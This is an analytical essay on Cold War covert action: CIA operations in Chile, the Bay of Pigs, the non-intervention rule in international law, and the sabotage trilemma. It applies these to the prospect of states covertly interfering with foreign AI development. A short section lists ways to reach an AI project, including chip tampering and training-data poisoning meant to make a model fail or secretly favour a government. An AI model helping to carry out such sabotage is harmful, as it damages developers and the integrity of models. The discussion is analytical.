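# Covert Intervention in the Cold War and Covert Interference in AI Development Abroad

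## What covert action is, and what the rule against intervention forbids

In a covert action, one state tries to change conditions in another while keeping its own role hidden or unacknowledged. The practice is old, but it became a regular part of policy during the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s until about 1990. The two governments and their allies secretly paid political parties and newspapers, armed rebels, backed coups and sabotaged a rival's technology. Over the same decades, their diplomats endorsed a series of international texts declaring that no state may intervene in another's affairs.

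Artificial intelligence has made covert intervention relevant again. Several governments now see the most capable AI systems as a source of economic and military power, and a government that fears a rival's progress can negotiate, try to outpace it, attack openly, or interfere in secret. Secret interference is worth trying only if it does real damage, and the consequences for the government behind it stay small only if the victim cannot show who was responsible. The Cold War left a good deal of evidence on both points, and those cases matter because there is little evidence from AI so far.

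### Covert, clandestine, overt

Most of the standard definitions of covert action come from American documents because Washington declassified them. This doesn't show that the United States carried out more covert action than other countries.

In December 1947 President Truman's National Security Council, worried about Soviet "psychological warfare", authorised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to run secret operations in peacetime. According to the historians' note in the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, the CIA got the job partly because it controlled unvouchered funds, which it could spend with little risk of exposure in Washington. On 18 June 1948 the council replaced that order with a broader one, NSC 10/2. It defined covert operations as those the government runs or sponsors so that its responsibility "is not evident to unauthorized persons"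 and so that, if they are uncovered, it can "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". Permitted activities included propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage, demolition and help for guerrillas. The order's definition excluded espionage and "armed conflict by recognized military forces".

The second half of that definition describes plausible deniability. The drafters expected some operations to be exposed, and they wanted leaders to be able to deny responsibility without the evidence plainly contradicting them. President Eisenhower's National Security Council kept the formula in its directive of December 1955. The Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, from the Senate inquiry into the CIA in the 1970s, also defines covert action by its deniability, as activity that furthers the sponsor's foreign policy and is concealed well enough for the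 sponsor to deny it plausibly.

From 1963, the White House committee that reviewed CIA proposals used "potential for exposure" as one of its informal criteria, along with cost and the chance of success. The committee and its successor approved 163 covert actions under President Kennedy and 142 under President Johnson up to February 1967. These were the larger actions. According to the State Department historians, the Church Committee estimated that only 14 percent of the several thousand projects the CIA had undertaken since 1961 were considered individually at that level.

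In 1991 Congress defined covert action, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The definition excludes intelligence gathering and "traditional" diplomatic, military and law-enforcement activities. The president must sign a written finding that the action is necessary, and may not use one to authorise a breach of the Constitution or any American statute. These limits do not include international law. Since 2014 the president has also had to draw up a written plan for responding if the public finds out.

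Covert action differs from overt military action in that its sponsor does not acknowledge it. Covert action can also be violent, and the 1948 list included demolition. If a state's armed forces bomb a factory and its ministers defend the raid at the United Nations, that is overt military action, but if the state's agents blow up the same factory and its ministers say nothing, it is covert. Because the test is what the sponsor intends and admits, an operation can still count as covert even when it has been widely and correctly traced to its sponsor.

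The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) uses "clandestine" for operations that conceal the activity itself and "covert" for those that conceal the sponsor. A spy who secretly copies a file wants nobody to know the copy exists, whereas a hired arsonist can hide only who employed him. In American practice, clandestine activity, unlike covert action, needs no presidential finding, though officials may have to notify Congress.

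### Sabotage, subversion and the price of secrecy

*Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) distinguishes covert action from sabotage and subversion, which people often use as loose synonyms for it. On its account, covert action describes only how a state handles its responsibility for an act, while sabotage and subversion describe what the act is supposed to do. Sabotage makes a system perform worse by increasing its friction, meaning the faults, delays and quarrels that every organisation has. An American field manual from the Second World War, for example, recommended misfiling essential documents and applying every regulation to the letter. Subversion manipulates people or institutions so that they serve the intervener's ends, which they can do while still working well.

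The same technique can serve either purpose. On this account, disinformation is sabotage if it makes citizens distrust all news and subversion if it moves them towards a particular candidate. Planting training data would be sabotage if the aim were to make an AI model fail at its work, and subversion if the aim were to make it quietly favour a foreign government's opinions. The terms are not settled, and Maschmeyer himself used "subversion" four years earlier for nearly any secret exploitation of an adversary's system, including exploitation that causes physical damage. The narrower sense is more useful here because it makes clear what would count as success.

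All of these methods face the secrecy-effect trade-off, an idea Rovner and colleagues take from earlier research on covert action. An operation big enough to matter involves more people, money and points of entry, any of which can expose it, while a small one stays hidden but changes little. Rovner and colleagues think this explains why the fires and infrastructure damage that European officials attribute to Russian sabotage, and that Moscow denies causing, have achieved little. Even if every accusation is true, the costs have been tiny compared with those of the war in Ukraine, and they have not reduced Western support for Kyiv.

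Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), breaks the problem down further. He measures an operation by three things:

- speed, the time from starting an operation until it produces effects
- intensity, which combines how badly it hurts each target with how many targets it hurts
- control, both over the system the infiltrators have entered and over the effects they produce through it

Infiltrators have to find a weakness in a system that other people designed, use it to gain access unnoticed, and keep control long enough to get the result they want. Reconnaissance slows them down. Wider access gives more people a chance to notice them, which limits how intense the effects can be. And since infiltrators know only part of the system, it may react in ways they did not foresee. The Morris Worm of 1988 was supposed to be a harmless tool for mapping the early internet, but it copied itself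 so aggressively that it caused massive disruption across the network.

Improving an operation's speed, severity or control tends to worsen the other two. An operation that is fast and severe is likely to go wrong or affect bystanders. One that is fast and tightly controlled will probably be too slight to matter, and one that is severe and tightly controlled will be extremely slow. Discovery usually ends the operation, because the victim can arrest the spy or delete the virus. Infiltration is therefore more fragile than a secret war fought through proxies, which can continue after everyone knows about it.

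Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, using interviews, leaked Russian documents and forensic reports, and found that the constraints held. This was a demanding test because Russia is a leading cyber power and Ukraine was much weaker. But all five operations came to light. An operation that nobody noticed can enter such a sample only if an archive opens or an insider talks, so the known record probably makes covert operations look clumsier than they are.

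There are other reasons to doubt the trilemma. The historian Michael Warner, whom Maschmeyer quotes, suggested that information technology may have "fixed covert action's problem of scale". Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of cyber operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that such operations can be used in many settings but become less effective as the sponsor's goals become more important and more urgent. An essay in War on the Rocks partly supports the trilemma. It says that US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, favours control and intensity and therefore takes weeks or months over operations that could help in hours. But it blames habits inherited from an intelligence agency rather than the technology, and if that is right, some of the slowness could be fixed. The trilemma is best read as a strong tendency. If Maschmeyer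 is right about urgency, a state that wants to stop a rival's AI project within months is in about the worst position to do it secretly.

### The rule against intervention

Secrecy lowers the risk of escalation and limits the damage to a government's reputation. Reputation is at stake because there is a rule against intervention, which developed in stages.

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. This covers an invasion, but not a bribe or a forged newspaper article. Article 2(7) does not prohibit a member from using such methods either, because it protects matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state only from intervention by the United Nations itself.

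The Charter of the Organization of American States (1948) set a broader rule that no state or group of states has the right to intervene, directly or indirectly and for any reason, in another's affairs. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention in the Domestic Affairs of States* (1965) applied nearly the same wording to all states. It also addressed typical covert methods by forbidding states to organize, finance, incite or even tolerate subversion, terrorism or armed action aimed at violently overthrowing another government.

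In 1965 the UN General Assembly stated that armed intervention and other forms of interference "are condemned". The *Declaration on Principles of International Law Friendly Relations and Co-operation among States* (1970) stated that the same acts "are in violation of international law". The change mattered because the United States had voted for the 1965 text while calling it "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". It made no such reservation in 1970.

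Assembly declarations do not bind states as treaties do, but they serve as evidence of what states accept as law. The International Court of Justice used them this way in its 1986 *Military and Paramilitary Activities* judgment, usually known as *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had been arming and financing the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued, and the United States took no part in the stage that decided the merits.

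The judges conceded that the Charter does not spell out a rule of non-intervention between states, but they found one in customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. To break the rule, interference must bear on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the judges called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention.

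The judges held that American money, training, weapons, intelligence and logistical support for the contras breached the rule against intervention. It was enough that the United States meant to force a change of policy and, to that end, supported armed bands who wanted to overthrow Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua did not have to prove that the United States shared that aim. Strictly humanitarian aid would have been lawful, but only if it went to everyone in need and not just to the contras and their dependents. The judges also held that ending American economic aid, cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposing a full trade embargo did not breach the rule against intervention, although they found that the embargo breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. They rejected the intervention complaint about these economic measures in a single sentence,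 without explaining why an embargo falls short of coercion when the 1970 declaration expressly forbids coercing a state by economic measures. The judgment therefore does not make clear where hard economic pressure becomes unlawful intervention.

The Court also limited how states may respond to intervention. Arming another country's rebels is wrongful but less grave than an armed attack, so a third state may not answer it with force. Only the victim state may take countermeasures, and these must be proportionate. The judges therefore held that even if Nicaragua had been sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador, as the United States claimed, this gave the United States no right to use force.

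The International Court of Justice held that the rule against intervention had survived frequent breaches. Conduct that breaks a customary rule can change it only if states claim a legal right to behave that way, and the Court found that they had not. American officials gave political reasons for intervening in other countries, but their legal justification was self-defence. Sceptics still doubt that a rule broken so often is much of a rule, and Dean Acheson, a former US Secretary of State, reportedly said "The hell with international law" during the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a government that hides its intervention makes no legal claim at all, so decades of secret intervention probably weakened the rule less than open defiance would have.

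*Pragmatism and Principle*, an essay on intelligence agencies in the online Virginia Law Review, points out that secrecy may change the politics of an act but not its legal status. In 1960 Israeli agents secretly seized the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann in Argentina. Once Argentina complained, the UN Security Council treated the abduction as it would have treated an open one. It found that such acts affect the sovereignty of a member state and called on Israel to make reparation. Israel had broken the rule against exercising state power on another country's soil without consent, not the rule against intervention, because it had not coerced Argentina over any policy.

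Whether interference is unlawful depends on the kind of act. A government that reads a foreign party's private messages before an election is spying, and international law largely does not address peacetime spying as such, though particular methods may break other rules. A government that announces in its own name which party it prefers is persuading, and interference without coercion is not unlawful intervention. Commentators whom the essay cites would call it coercive to shut down one party's online services on the eve of the vote. They say the same of spreading false news before a vote, which is harder to accept, since a deceived voter has not given way to pressure. Secret money for a peaceful party is just as hard to classify, because the specific ban on financing in the 1965 and 1970 declarations concerns groups that aim at violent overthrow.

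Cyber operations are even harder to classify. The Tallinn Manual, a private restatement of the law on cyber warfare, records its experts' agreement that an operation which damages another state's cyber infrastructure violates that state's sovereignty. The experts could not agree about malware that sits in a system without doing physical damage, and it is not obvious which of these cases would cover secretly spoiling an AI model's training run.

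### What it means to detect an operation

Whether anyone "detected" an operation is too coarse a question, because the word covers four separate events:

1. The victim notices harm.
2. The victim recognises that somebody caused it deliberately.
3. The victim attributes it to a particular state.
4. The victim chooses to say so in public.

An operation can stall at any of them. Saboteurs must get in unseen, but the damage is usually visible, so the first step usually happens eventually unless the loss is small enough to pass for ordinary underperformance. The second is difficult because machines break and projects run late without foreign interference too. Rovner and colleagues stress how hard it often is to tell foreign sabotage from internal dysfunction. Mistakes happen in both directions. After a train derailed in India in 2016, killing 151 people, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy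 directed from Pakistan. Forensic reports then ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track, and investigators filed no charges.

Covert methods are meant to block the third step, attribution. A victim may be sure that an attack took place and still be wrong about who was behind it. During the American War of Independence, a petty criminal sabotaged British naval shipyards under the delusion that he had the full backing of the American authorities, and alarmed officers blamed a much larger and better-directed gang. A victim may also know who was responsible but be unable to prove it. Britain's National Security Act of 2023 made sabotage a specific offence, but only where the saboteur acts for or in the interests of a foreign state, and Rovner and colleagues expect prosecutors to struggle to show that.

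A government that knows who attacked it may choose to stay silent. It may want to rebuild its defences without tipping off the attacker, or to keep studying the attacker's methods. It may also fear that a public accusation would create pressure to retaliate when it would rather not. The absence of an accusation is therefore weak evidence that nobody noticed the attack. When a government does make an accusation, it may be mistaken, or may be using the accusation to cover up bad maintenance.

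### Where an outsider could reach an AI project

A frontier AI project, one that aims to build the most capable models of its day, needs many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design and make, and data centres with enough electricity and cooling to run them. It also needs very large amounts of data and people with the rare skill of turning chips and data into a working model. The training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce the model, uses all of these. The project also needs political permission, which means planning consent and a grid connection for the data centre, and a government and public willing to tolerate it. An outsider could interfere with any of these. A foreign intelligence service could tamper with chips before delivery, cut the power, poison the data, hire away or threaten the researchers, or secretly pay for a campaign against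 the data centre.

Nuclear weapons programmes are roughly comparable to AI development. Both depend on scarce experts, specialised parts from foreign suppliers and years of political support. Rovner and colleagues regard the supply chains of nuclear programmes as natural openings for sabotage, but doubt that sabotage alone can stop a determined state, since its engineers can replace faulty parts, find other suppliers and keep what they have learned. AI developers can recover in a similar way. They save copies of a model during training and can go back to an earlier one after a failure, provided they realise that something has gone wrong and roughly when it began.

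## Chile, 1964 to 1973: secret money, economic pressure and exposure

The CIA made its first large effort to sway a foreign election in Italy, months after President Truman's National Security Council authorised it to run secret operations. Before the vote of April 1948, it passed money to the Christian Democrats and smaller centre parties, while the Soviet Union funded the Italian Communists. American officials also warned openly that aid would stop if the Communists and their Socialist allies won. The Christian Democrats won comfortably. Officials in Washington concluded that secret election money worked, though nobody can say how much it added to the margin.

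Chile is a much better documented case. The main source is the Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff study based on secret government files and officials' testimony. The committee also printed the study in its volume *Intelligence Activities*. Until November 1970, American officials tried to keep Salvador Allende out of the presidency. After he took office, they used many of the same Chilean contacts and channels to weaken his government.

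### Frei's campaign in 1964

Chile had had unbroken constitutional rule since 1932. Allende, a Marxist from the Socialist Party, wanted to nationalise the copper mines and redistribute income. He had lost the 1958 presidential election by less than three percent of the vote. After Fidel Castro's revolution in Cuba, American officials feared a second communist government in the region. They made Chile the showcase of the Alliance for Progress, their aid programme for Latin America, and openly gave or lent the country well over a billion dollars between 1962 and 1969.

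The White House committee that reviewed CIA proposals, later known as the 40 Committee, secretly authorised more than $3 million between 1962 and 1964 to keep the left from winning. The CIA spent $2.6 million of this supporting the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei, which covered slightly more than half the cost of his campaign. Officials decided not to tell Frei. Intermediaries delivered the cash, and a businessman passed some of it on as if it came from private donors. The CIA also kept paying the Radical Party's candidate, so that Frei would look like a moderate under attack from both the right and the left.

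Besides providing campaign money, the CIA ran what it called a scare campaign, which used pictures of Soviet tanks and Cuban firing squads and was directed especially at women. In late June 1964, one CIA-funded group was producing 24 radio newscasts and distributing 3,000 posters each day. Some material was "black" propaganda, which the CIA wrote but attributed to others, such as the Chilean Communist Party.

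Frei won about 56 percent of the vote. A CIA study concluded that without American help he would still have finished first, but with a plurality instead of a majority. The Church Committee found nothing in the files to explain why officials thought a plurality was not enough.

The CIA spent almost $2 million more in Chile between the two presidential elections. It considered the March 1969 congressional election a success because ten of the twelve candidates it had chosen won, although the Christian Democrats' share of the vote had fallen from 43 percent in 1965 to 31 percent. Several officials later told the committee that the CIA's secret help had contributed to the party's decline. In 1964 the CIA had done much of the local organising that the party should have learned to do for itself.

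### The failed campaign of 1970

The constitution barred Frei from a second consecutive term, and Allende stood again in 1970. The State Department doubted that the United States should get involved. In March the 40 Committee agreed to a compromise under which the CIA would run "spoiling" operations against Allende but fund neither of his opponents. The committee approved $125,000 that month and another $300,000 in June. The CIA spent between $800,000 and $1 million in total, including money for projects too small to need the committee's approval.

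International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), the American company that owned most of Chile's telephone system, gave about $350,000 to the conservative candidate, Jorge Alessandri, and his party. The CIA turned down ITT's offer to pass money through the agency but advised the company on how to deliver it safely, in effect helping ITT do what the agency's own instructions forbade. Other American businesses gave a similar amount. The CIA estimated that Cuba gave Allende's campaign about $350,000 and that the Soviet Union added an unknown sum.

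On 4 September Allende came first with 36.3 percent of the vote, less than two points ahead of Alessandri. The spoiling campaign had failed, and it had made many of the CIA's Chilean agents too conspicuous to be of much further use. Several left the country.

### Track I, Track II and the killing of General Schneider

Because no candidate had won a majority, Chile's Congress had to choose between Allende and Alessandri on 24 October. Officials in Washington pursued two approaches, which the few people who knew about both called Track I and Track II.

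Track I consisted of everything the 40 Committee approved. Its first plan was for the Chilean Congress to elect Alessandri, who would resign at once so that Frei could stand in a new election. The committee set aside $250,000 for this, but the only proposal for using it was to bribe members of Congress. Officials soon judged that unworkable, and nobody spent the money. Meanwhile, the CIA spread predictions of economic collapse through the foreign press. By its own incomplete count, it was directly responsible for 726 articles, broadcasts and similar items in six weeks. Its briefings also changed the thrust of a *Time* cover story on Allende.

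The plan needed Frei, but his part remains unclear. The Church Committee's staff wrote that he refused to interfere with the constitutional process. However, a 1975 White House memo refers to his "tacit participation in coup plotting in 1970". The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, released the memo.

Track II began on 15 September, when President Nixon ordered Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, to prevent Allende from taking office. Helms's notes of the meeting include the words "make the economy scream". Nixon told him to keep the operation secret from the State and Defense Departments and the American ambassador. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was the only member of the 40 Committee who knew. According to *CIA Machinations in Chile*, an article in the agency's own journal, the Track II teams used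 the committee's approval of Track I as cover. They were hiding the operation from other American officials as well as from Chileans.

Both tracks eventually aimed at a coup. Track I depended on Frei's consent, while under Track II the CIA dealt directly with Chilean officers. It made 21 contacts with key military and police officers between 5 and 20 October, and assured those who favoured a coup that they would have strong American support.

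General René Schneider, the army's commander, insisted that the military respect the constitution. The CIA knew that every group of plotters planned to begin by abducting him, and it gave one group three submachine guns and some tear gas. On 22 October plotters tried to seize Schneider and fatally shot him when he resisted. The Church Committee concluded that the attackers apparently belonged to a different group from the one that received the guns. The officers who received the guns later returned them, apparently unused. The CIA had also been in touch with the attackers, but had withdrawn its support for their plan a week before the attack.

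The CIA had pressed for a coup that it knew would start with Schneider's kidnapping, although it would be wrong to say on this evidence that CIA guns killed him. Helms later told senators that he did not believe the president's instructions included assassination and that he had made this clear to his staff. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA withheld from the committee records showing that it paid the killers $35,000 after the murder to help them flee the country and to hide its own role. Schneider's family sued Kissinger in 2001, and American courts dismissed the case without ruling on the facts.

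After the shooting, the State Department drafted a message of sympathy from Nixon that called the attack "a stain on the pages of contemporary history". The draft, which the National Security Archive has published, went to Kissinger, who was supervising the coup effort. Nixon had kept the State Department out of Track II, so the drafters may well have been sincere.

The plot failed, and Congress elected Allende by 153 votes to 35. The CIA needed another ten months to rebuild its network among Chilean officers.

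### Money for the opposition, 1970 to 1973

Three days after Allende's inauguration in November 1970, Nixon told his National Security Council that if there was a way to bring Allende down, "we should do it". In public, American officials kept relations "cool but correct", partly to avoid giving Allende a foreign enemy to rally Chileans against.

During Salvador Allende's presidency, the 40 Committee approved more than $7 million for his opponents. More than half of this went to opposition parties, which used some of it to buy radio stations and newspapers. The CIA spent $1.5 million to support *El Mercurio*, the country's largest newspaper. It also paid for most of the work of an opposition research organisation, whose staff drafted many of the bills that opposition members introduced in Congress.

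Officials tried to separate this support from help for people who wanted a coup, but only partly succeeded. They refused to fund the truck owners whose strikes were paralysing the country, but funded business groups that supported the strikers. In November 1972 the CIA learned that one of these groups had passed $2,800 to the strikers, against the agency's rules. The agency rebuked the group but gave it more money the next month. The CIA had also given $38,500 to Patria y Libertad, a far-right group, during the Track II weeks, and about $7,000 more until 1971. Patria y Libertad later claimed responsibility for a failed coup in June 1973.

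Meanwhile, American intelligence analysts were becoming less worried about Allende. Soon after his election, an interdepartmental group had concluded that the United States had no vital interests in Chile. In August 1971 analysts reported that *El Mercurio* had kept its independence, yet a month later the 40 Committee approved $700,000 to save it. In 1972 the analysts thought the prospects for Chilean democracy were better than at any time since Allende's inauguration. They praised the opposition for its resilience, without knowing that the CIA was funding it.

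### The squeeze on credit and spare parts

The third part of the policy was economic pressure. Chile earned four-fifths of its foreign currency from copper, owed large debts from earlier governments, and bought essential spare parts from American firms, usually on short-term credit. A secret presidential directive of November 1970 ordered officials to stop new aid, use American influence in international lending institutions to oppose new loans, and discourage private investment. According to the Church Committee's figures, this funding fell quickly.

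| Source of credit or aid | Earlier level | Under Allende |
|---|---|---|
| American bilateral aid | $35 million (1969) | $1.5 million (1971) |
| US Export-Import Bank credits | $29 million (1969) | none (1971) |
| Inter-American Development Bank loans | $46 million (1970) | $2 million (1972) |
| Short-term American commercial credit | about $300 million (Frei years) | about $30 million (1972) |

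By late 1972, according to Chile's economy ministry, almost a third of the diesel trucks at the Chuquicamata copper mine and a third of state-owned buses were out of service for lack of parts or tires. Chile still had some access to foreign credit. Payments continued on older loans, the International Monetary Fund lent about $90 million, and Chile obtained some $600 million in credits from communist and Western sources in 1972, though it could draw on these only gradually.

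Chileans could see most of this. They knew which loans had stopped, and in January 1972 Nixon publicly threatened to cut off aid to countries that seized American property without fair compensation. That December Allende told the United Nations that Chile was suffering "large-scale external pressure". The directive was secret, as were the payments to the parties and newspapers that blamed Allende for the shortages.

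The economic pressure began before Chile nationalised the copper mines, although American officials cited the mines to justify it. The secret directive came eight months before nationalisation in July 1971, and in May 1971 the Export-Import Bank announced that it was holding up a $21 million credit for Boeing airliners. After nationalising the mines, Chile deducted "excess profits" from the compensation, so that the American companies ended up owing money. Chile's finances gave lenders real reasons for caution, but the committee judged that political opposition to Allende drove American policy more than technical judgements did, and the timing of the directive and the credit delay supports that view.

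### Who caused the coup

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died during the attack, reportedly by suicide. General Augusto Pinochet's junta closed Congress, banned the Marxist parties, and imprisoned, tortured and killed opponents. Pinochet ruled for almost 17 years.

The United States had sought a coup in 1970. In November 1971 the CIA's Santiago station proposed that its work with Chilean officers should aim at a coup, but headquarters refused because it had no authority for that. The next month the CIA gave a Chilean officer a packet that included a forged letter, intended to turn the army against Allende's supposed dealings with Cuban intelligence. By January 1972 it had penetrated a group of plotters that it thought might mount a successful coup, and was in contact with the group's leader through an intermediary. It also drew up lists of people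 to arrest and installations to seize, though it told the committee that it never gave them to the Chilean military. From July 1973 until the coup, it received reports on the plans of the group that carried it out.

The Church Committee found "no hard evidence" of direct American help with the coup, but thought the United States had "probably" given officers the impression that it would not mind one. In a report on its activities in Chile, the CIA (2000) denied intervening in the coup. The Harvard Crimson's *Coverup in The Senate* (1975) attacked the committee's conclusions as half-truths and omissions, given how much American money had gone to Allende's enemies.

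The case that domestic causes were decisive is that Chileans did much without American encouragement, or even against American advice, and that the officers had enough motive and opportunity for the 1973 coup without the CIA. In July 1964 the country's military chiefs proposed a coup if Allende won, and the CIA station chief replied that the United States was absolutely opposed. Two regiments revolted in October 1969, when Frei was still president. Allende took office with little more than a third of the vote and tried to transform the economy while his opponents controlled Congress. His government printed money to cover its deficits, and inflation reached triple digits. Copper miners, truck owners, shopkeepers and doctors went on strike. In August 1973 the Chamber of Deputies voted 81 to 47 to accuse the government of breaking the constitution.

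But American money had become part of these domestic causes. Observers agreed that the truck owners' two long strikes could not have lasted on union funds alone, although nobody has established how much CIA money reached them. In its files, the CIA credited *El Mercurio* with an important role in "setting the stage" for the coup, but an agency has reasons to overstate the success of its own projects. Foreign credit dried up just as copper strikes cut export earnings, and the committee called the combined effect on Chile's foreign currency position devastating. American policy seems to have made a coup more likely and led officers to expect that Washington would welcome one. Nobody has shown that the United States planned or directed the 1973 coup, or that Allende would have survived if the United States had stayed out.

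### How the secret came out

Many Chileans suspected American involvement from the start, though the proof came later, mostly from Washington. In 1964 there was "too much unexplained money, too many leaflets, too many broadcasts", the committee's staff wrote, and in November 1965 Allende hinted in a *New York Times* interview that the United States had helped defeat him.

The columnist Jack Anderson published secret memos about ITT and the CIA, and in 1973 a Senate subcommittee under Frank Church investigated. Charles Meyer, formerly the State Department's senior official for Latin America, falsely testified that the United States had "financed no candidates, no political parties" in Chile. In April 1974 CIA director William Colby told a closed session of a House committee that the 40 Committee had authorised $11 million for Chile since 1962. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported on a summary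 of that testimony on 8 September, according to an account reposted by the newsletter csloh. Eight days later President Ford acknowledged the operations at a press conference, ending about ten years of weakening plausible deniability.

Congress had known little about these operations, as the CIA briefed its members in some fashion on only eight of the 33 projects in Chile that the 40 Committee approved. In December 1974 Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to Congress "in a timely fashion". Six committees were entitled to these reports. The requirement also made it hard for a president to claim later that he had not known about an operation. Cumming (2006), of the Congressional Research Service, attributed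 the law to revelations about covert military operations in Southeast Asia as well as to those about Chile.

The Senate set up the Church Committee in January 1975, after Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The administration resisted the inquiry. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger told his staff to refuse a request for cables, and Ford opposed a public hearing on Chile after advisers warned that it would discourage foreign politicians from working with the CIA. Colby offered a compromise in which Chile would be the only covert action discussed in public. The committee held its hearing on 4 and 5 December 1975. Its studies of the Congo, Indonesia, Laos and a fourth country are still secret, which is one reason why so much of what outsiders know about covert action comes from Chile.

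The staff report concluded that governments should use covert action only against severe threats to national security, and that it was "far from clear" that Chile had posed one. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. A 1980 law cut the committees entitled to reports on covert action to those two and let the president inform only eight congressional leaders in the most sensitive cases. The 1991 law that defined covert action repealed Hughes-Ryan. It also stopped presidents from approving operations retroactively, as Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* notes.

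### Whether attention from Congress restrains covert action

Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, argue that congressional attention mattered more than these rules. They used software to sort about 1.8 million floor speeches in Congress from 1945 to 1991, measured the share about intelligence oversight, and compared it with known American attempts at covert regime change from 1947 to 1989. When attention was high (at the 90th percentile), the estimated chance that the United States would start an operation was less than a third of the chance when attention was low (at the 10th percentile). Whether the president's party controlled Congress made no clear difference. New operations declined before the reforms of the mid-1970s and increased again in the 1980s, when many of the rules were still in force.

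Officials know that public discussion threatens secrecy. In 1973, before Congress had passed any of the new laws, State Department officials were already worried about this in Chile's case. One said that exposure in the United States would get far more attention and be more widely believed in Chile than anything Chileans could say themselves. Another wrote that recent disclosures had made the potential damage "far greater than in the past". The 40 Committee continued to fund Allende's opponents, but avoided firmer commitments to the coup plotters to preserve deniability.

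Nedal and Schramm do not draw strong causal conclusions from the statistics alone. Attention rose during the same years in which the Vietnam War discredited intervention and relations with Moscow improved, and data from one country cannot easily separate these influences. The internal documents strengthen the causal claim. They also show that attention changed how the United States intervened as well as how often. In Angola in 1975, the administration limited aid to the factions fighting the Soviet-backed side because it feared Congress, and it relied more on South Africa, France and other partners. This restraint depends on legislators and journalists who are free to publish what they learn, so the finding may not hold for the Soviet Union or China.

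## Cuba in 1961 and the Dominican Republic in 1965: one intervention hidden, one open

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The CIA had armed and trained them, and American officials denied any part in the invasion. Four years later, President Lyndon Johnson feared that a rebellion in the Dominican Republic would produce another Castro, so he sent American troops there and announced the landing himself.

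The United States intervened in both Caribbean countries for nearly the same reason, so the two cases show fairly well what changes when a government hides its role. The comparison is imperfect because Castro had a settled government, a large militia and Soviet support, whereas the Dominican Republic was in a civil war and one side wanted American help.

### How deniability changed the plan for Cuba

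The CIA developed the invasion plan under President Eisenhower in 1960 and trained the exiles in Guatemala. The day before he left office, Eisenhower advised John F. Kennedy to continue the effort and speed it up, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*.

The CIA wanted to land the exiles near Trinidad, a town close to the Escambray Mountains. Declassified records at the National Archives describe a plan in which aircraft would first destroy all of Castro's combat planes and the exiles would then seize the high ground around the town. If they could not hold it, they would retreat into the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. The Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, and his assistant secretary for Latin America opposed the plan because it would look like an American landing from the Second World War and be too easy to trace to Washington.

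Within days the CIA offered alternatives. Of these, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, preferred a landing at the Bay of Pigs, known as the Zapata plan. But they said none of the alternatives was as likely to succeed as Trinidad, according to a chronology reposted by the A-Mark Foundation, an American nonprofit. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, praised the CIA for making the landing "unspectacular and quiet, and plausibly Cuban in its essentials". Kennedy then asked for further changes to make the landing look more like a guerrilla operation from inside Cuba.

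The Bay of Pigs had an airstrip near the beach, which helped the cover story because the exiles could claim their bombers were flying from Cuban soil. But swamps surrounded the beaches and the Escambray Mountains were about 80 miles away, so the exiles no longer had a line of retreat.

The need for deniability also weakened the air attack. A record that the CIA released in 2024 describes an "Air Force Defection Plan", under which the bombers would appear to belong to Cuban pilots who had turned against Castro. On 15 April exiles in B-26 bombers with Cuban markings attacked Castro's airfields, and another pilot landed in Miami and claimed to be a defector. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, unknowingly repeated the false story there, but reporters soon found inconsistencies in it. The attack left Castro with several working combat planes.

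The exiles' planes were due to strike again at dawn on 17 April, as the landing began. The evening before, Rusk passed on Kennedy's suggestion that no more planes should fly until they could use the captured airstrip, unless there were operational reasons against waiting. The State Department's *CIA memorandum, May 31* records that Colonel Jack Hawkins, who led the project's military planning, objected strongly. General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, and Richard Bissell, its head of secret operations, went to see Rusk but did not get the strike reinstated. The crews were already in their cockpits when they learned it was cancelled. At 4:30 in the morning Cabell asked for navy fighters to protect the exiles' ships, but Kennedy refused, according to Cabell's *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Central Intelligence Agency* for the official inquiry.

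Castro's remaining planes sank two supply ships. The exiles ran short of ammunition and gave up on 19 April, and Cuban forces captured more than 1,100 of them. Near the end, the CIA let American contract pilots fly missions over the beach. According to the agency's official history, published by the National Security Archive, captured crews were to call themselves mercenaries, and the United States would deny knowing about them.

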